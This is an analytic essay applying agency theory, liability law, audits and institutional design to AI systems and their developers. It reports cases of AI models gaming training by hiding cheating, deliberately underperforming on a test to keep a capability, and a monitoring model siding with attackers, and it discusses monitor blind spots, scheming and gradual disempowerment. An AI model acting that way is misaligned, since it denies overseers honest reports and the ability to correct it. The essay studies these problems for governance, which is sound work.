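Young monarchs with able advisers have both kept and lost their thrones. Louis XIV became king of France at four, and his chief minister, Cardinal Mazarin, amassed one of the largest fortunes in Europe but left him a stronger kingdom. Edward V of England inherited the throne at 12, in 1483, and within three months his uncle and protector had taken it as Richard III. Mazarin could collect a rent from his position but could not take the throne, whereas Richard had a claim to it and enough armed supporters to press that claim. Agency theory is a reasonable guide to AI systems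 in Mazarin's position, but we cannot use it to predict whether they will stay in that position.

Other researchers use the theory but don't find it reassuring, as Hanson does. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) applies it to *scheming*, in which an AI agent secretly pursues goals of its own. On this view, scheming combines hidden information with conflicting aims, a problem economists have studied for decades in designing rules for dishonest people.

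### Penalties for a machine

A fine deters cheating if the chance of being caught multiplied by the fine exceeds the gain. If a company gains £10 million by cheating and has a one in ten chance of being caught, the fine must exceed £100 million. A company that owns only £60 million cannot lose more than that, so deterring it requires a chance of being caught above one in six. Prison sentences help because managers cannot pass them on to shareholders.

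The same arithmetic applies when developers train a model. If cheating earns it 10 points and the trainers notice one cheat in ten, they must deduct more than 100 points for each cheat they notice, or training will on average strengthen the cheating. But if that one in ten includes every clumsy cheat and no skilful one, even a deduction of a million points will only teach the model to cheat skilfully. Something like this happened when OpenAI penalised a model for writing about cheating and it learned to cheat without mentioning it. Companies can learn to hide misconduct too, but a model in training can try out far more ways of doing so.

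Once a model is in use, its developer can restrict, retrain or delete it. This may stop the harm whether or not the model cares about being penalised. These measures deter the model only if it expects them and acts to avoid them, but then it also has a reason to conceal what it does. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet read in Apollo's documents that it would lose its arithmetic ability if it scored well, it scored badly. Such threats are safest when the developer can reliably detect concealment, but the developer would then have less need of them.

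Penalties are therefore more likely to work on the people who build and use AI. List would hold them responsible for their part in designing, authorising or operating a system, but he worries that this may not cover all the harm, because a system might do something nobody foresaw even if everyone took reasonable care. For high-stakes uses he proposes a licence with one of two conditions. Either the system must be able to make moral judgements, with the necessary information and control over its choices, or its legal representatives must accept full responsibility, which they might have to back with assets or insurance. He also favours a device like an aircraft's flight recorder, so that investigators could reconstruct the system's decisions. If nobody can build a system that meets the moral standard, he suggests *strict liability*, under which its owners or operators pay for any harm even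 if they were not at fault.

*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects that a program with no moral sense could still save lives by diagnosing patients better than doctors do, and that a ban would sacrifice those lives. It also calls strict liability unfair, because it makes people pay for harm that, by assumption, was not their fault. A company's directors have at least agreed to answer for the company, but nobody has quite agreed to answer for a program that keeps changing after it is sold. The reply suggests a no-fault insurance scheme for medical AI, which would compensate patients without blaming anyone.

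But liability also affects how careful people are. Imagine that the diagnostic program causes £2 million of harm a year, and that a £500,000 improvement would halve it. A developer that pays for all the harm would save £1 million a year by making the improvement, while one that pays a flat fee into an insurance fund would save nothing. The fund could charge more for riskier programs, but it would need a reliable way to measure the risk.

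Strict liability has a different weakness, because no company could pay for a catastrophe. Once the damage exceeds everything a developer owns, the developer pays nothing for any further damage. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award extra damages when a smaller accident could have become a catastrophe. If an accident carried a one-in-a-million chance of a disaster costing £1 trillion, the extra damages would be £1 million. This would give developers a reason to avoid disasters they could never pay for, but courts would have to estimate probabilities that experts disagree about.

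Identifying who is liable is also harder when AI agents pass work to other agents. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) analyses this problem in terms of principals and agents. Kolt explains that under the common law, an agent may normally appoint a subagent only if it reasonably believes that the principal consents, or in an emergency when it cannot reach the principal. AI agents can create subagents in seconds, and the user may never learn of them.

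### Auditors and divided power

Fines work only if somebody discovers the offence. Human monitors struggle with AI because, as Kolt notes, people use these systems partly to work faster than any human could check. One solution is to have AI systems monitor one another, much as political constitutions divide power among people with different interests.

This works only if the monitors make different mistakes. Two monitors that each miss one attack in ten will both miss only one in a hundred if their mistakes are independent, but one in ten if they have the same blind spot. Copies of one model probably share many blind spots, and even models from different companies have learned from much the same text. When METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to investigate the Hugging Face attack, the model tended to adopt the point of view of the attackers, some of which were copies of itself.

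Großmann's *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites mathematical proofs that no general method can certify that a sufficiently complex system will always behave as intended. Großmann accepts that these are worst-case results and that narrower systems can still be checked reliably. Similar proofs exist for ordinary software, which engineers still find worth testing. The proofs therefore count against a permanent certificate of safety but not against regular audits.

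The rules for auditing AI developers still leave much to the developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but it does not require them to use any. In 2024 the governor vetoed a bill that would have required yearly independent audits. The new act also prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Its fines go up to $1 million per violation. If the chance of detection were 10%, a fine of that size would deter only violations that gained the developer less than $100,000. For developers of this size, bad publicity is probably a bigger deterrent.

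The European Union goes further. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and a voluntary code from 2025 describes how they can comply. Developers who sign the code agree to appoint independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anybody qualified. The developer chooses the evaluator, much as Gujarat's factories once chose their auditors, and the code creates no common fund to pay for the work. The European Commission can also appoint its own experts to evaluate a model, which is closer to Gujarat's reformed system. Fines under the act can reach 3% of worldwide revenue, so a company with revenue of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. If the chance of detection were 10%, a fine of that size would be enough to deter a violation that gained the company up to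 €30 million.

Some evaluators do not depend on fees. Taxpayers fund Britain's AI Security Institute, and METR has said that it accepts no payment from AI companies for its evaluations. They still need access to unreleased models, and a developer that can refuse access has some power over an evaluator that criticises it.

### Two layers of misreporting

AI developers are institutions too, and they stand to gain from a favourable report. In a 2024 post, the AI researcher Stephen Casper compared the leading laboratories with the misaligned systems they worry about. Commercial incentives can lead a laboratory away from the public's interests, just as a badly chosen reward can lead a model away from its designer's.

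A regulator may therefore receive a false picture because a model behaved unusually well in its tests, because the developer left something out, or both. Let us say that 20% of new models have a dangerous flaw, that the developer's tests find 70% of these flaws, and that the developer reports 80% of those it finds. The regulator then hears about 56% of the flaws. The chance that a model with a clean report is dangerous is

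0.2 × 0.44 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.44) ≈ 10%

An auditor who made the developer report everything it found would reduce this only to 7%, because the tests would still miss the same flaws. Perfect tests without the auditor would reduce it to about 5%. An audit therefore needs to examine both how well the tests work and whether the developer reported the results honestly. A developer in a hurry could also choose tests that its model was likely to pass, and everyone involved could still report the results truthfully.

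Developers reply that they have restrained themselves. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to define intolerable levels of risk and not to develop or release any model whose risks they could not keep below those levels. But each company sets its own thresholds, and competition can weaken its commitment. OpenAI's safety framework of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

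AI developers' main defence is that a careful developer who stopped would leave AI development to careless ones. They can also argue that they understand their models best, and that publishing every detail of a test could help attackers. Some of them have disclosed bad news. OpenAI explained how it came to release a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, and researchers at Anthropic helped show that teams of Claude agents could behave worse than one agent alone. These disclosures are evidence that developers don't simply conceal bad news, but they don't show how much developers leave out, since makers of antidepressants also published some of their failed trials. Every developer can make the argument about careless competitors, so it supports rules that bind them all better than it supports trusting any one of them.

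### Institutions that no longer need people

A company's need for staff and customers restrains it even when it is badly audited. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that AI could remove this restraint without any machine rebelling or suddenly becoming much more capable.

The argument begins with the claim that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well, but not automatically. People steer them deliberately by voting, going on strike and choosing what to buy. These systems also serve people because they depend on people's labour and spending. About 60% of American national income goes to labour, a share that has been stable for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Coffee drinkers can get coffee because they have money, and most of them have money because somebody needs their work.

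An institution's dependence on people gives them something to withhold. In August 1991, Soviet special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the attempted coup soon collapsed. But dependence alone does not guarantee good treatment, since plantations depended completely on slaves' labour and served their owners' interests.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people would lose much of this power if machines did the work. Oil provides a partial test, since a government with enough of it hardly needs to tax its citizens. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross found that oil-rich countries tended to be less democratic. In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who followed countries over much longer periods, found that oil did not make countries less democratic. Norway grew rich on oil and stayed democratic, though it was already a democracy when it found the oil. Pensioners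 in many countries also have considerable political influence, though they do little paid work. People can apparently keep their power without being economically necessary, at least where elections already work. But even oil states need human soldiers and officials, so we can't tell from these cases what would happen if governments needed neither.

Competition may push companies to hand decisions to AI, because a company that keeps people in charge of every decision may lose to one that does not. AI systems may also pursue existing harmful incentives more effectively than people do. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, in which people stay prosperous but lose their influence, and a worse one, in which AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities.

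If workers earn 60 of a country's income of 100, and AI raises that income to 1,000 but cuts their share to 3%, they earn 30, half as much as before. A 10% tax on the other 970, paid out to the workers, would bring them to 127, more than twice their original income. The disagreement is over whether workers could still get such a tax passed. Kulveit and colleagues doubt it, because AI companies would use their wealth to influence politicians and public opinion, and a state that lived on taxes from AI profits would have little reason to listen to its citizens. Most of their argument rests on this claim that people who lose power in one area find it harder to defend in others. To call the result an existential catastrophe, they must also show that people could never recover.

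Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds it implausible that people would let the decline Kulveit and colleagues describe happen without resisting. He argues that they include only feedback that speeds up the decline and neglect conflict, organised resistance and changes of mind. He cites the historian Alex Roland's idea that people decide whether to use the possibilities technology opens up.

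This is a good objection to any claim that the decline is inevitable. It is strongest for the early stages, when workers can still strike and governments still need their taxes. It is weaker for the later stages if, as Kulveit and colleagues argue, AI would erode the means of resistance as well as the jobs. They also discuss whether people would notice and organise, but only to explain why this might fail. Jedlička doesn't offer much reassurance either, since he thinks the expectation of powerful AI could itself cause serious social upheaval.

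Obedient AI systems might not help people avoid the problem, because a thousand loyal AI advisers could each correctly tell their own company to replace its staff before its competitors did. Großmann points out more generally that a system made of well-aligned parts need not be well aligned. Kulveit and colleagues also think that aligning individual systems would not be enough, and they admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to prevent the outcome they fear.

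Developers could train AI soldiers and officials to refuse unlawful orders, which would replace some of the restraint that human consciences now provide. But whoever controlled the training could remove the refusal from every copy at once, a power the Soviet coup plotters of 1991 did not have over their troops.

### Institutions inside the machine

Some researchers want to use institutional design to align AI systems. Chai (2026), in *Alignment as Institutional Design*, compares today's training methods to a city without property rights, where the police have to supervise every transaction. Chai would divide a system into five modules, for exploration, reasoning, knowledge, rules and adaptation, and have them compete for computing power. A module that harmed the work of the others would lose resources, so good behaviour would be its best option. People would still choose and oversee the structure.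 Chai expects misalignment to become disadvantageous, detectable and correctable, but does not promise perfect behaviour.

The proposal is conceptual, and much depends on how the system measures each module's performance. If modules can win resources by seeming useful, competition will favour those that seem useful, just as England's star ratings rewarded ambulance trusts that seemed fast. Clear boundaries between modules could still make it easier to identify which one had failed. But developers do not generally build language models out of separate parts with jobs like these, so testing the idea would require a different design.

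Harré considers firms that employ AI agents alongside people and borrows from the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities share pastures, fisheries and irrigation water without exhausting them. One practice she found in successful communities was to punish a first offence lightly and later ones more severely.

Escalating fines depend on offenders who stay around. A farmer who takes too much water might gain 3 each time and pay fines of 1, 2, 4 and then 8. The fine exceeds the gain from the third offence on, so if he expects to farm there for decades, he will soon find that taking extra water loses him money. An AI agent that exists for only one task would never face more than the first fine. The community could instead keep a single record for all copies of a model and fine its developer, who has money to lose and expects to be in business next year.
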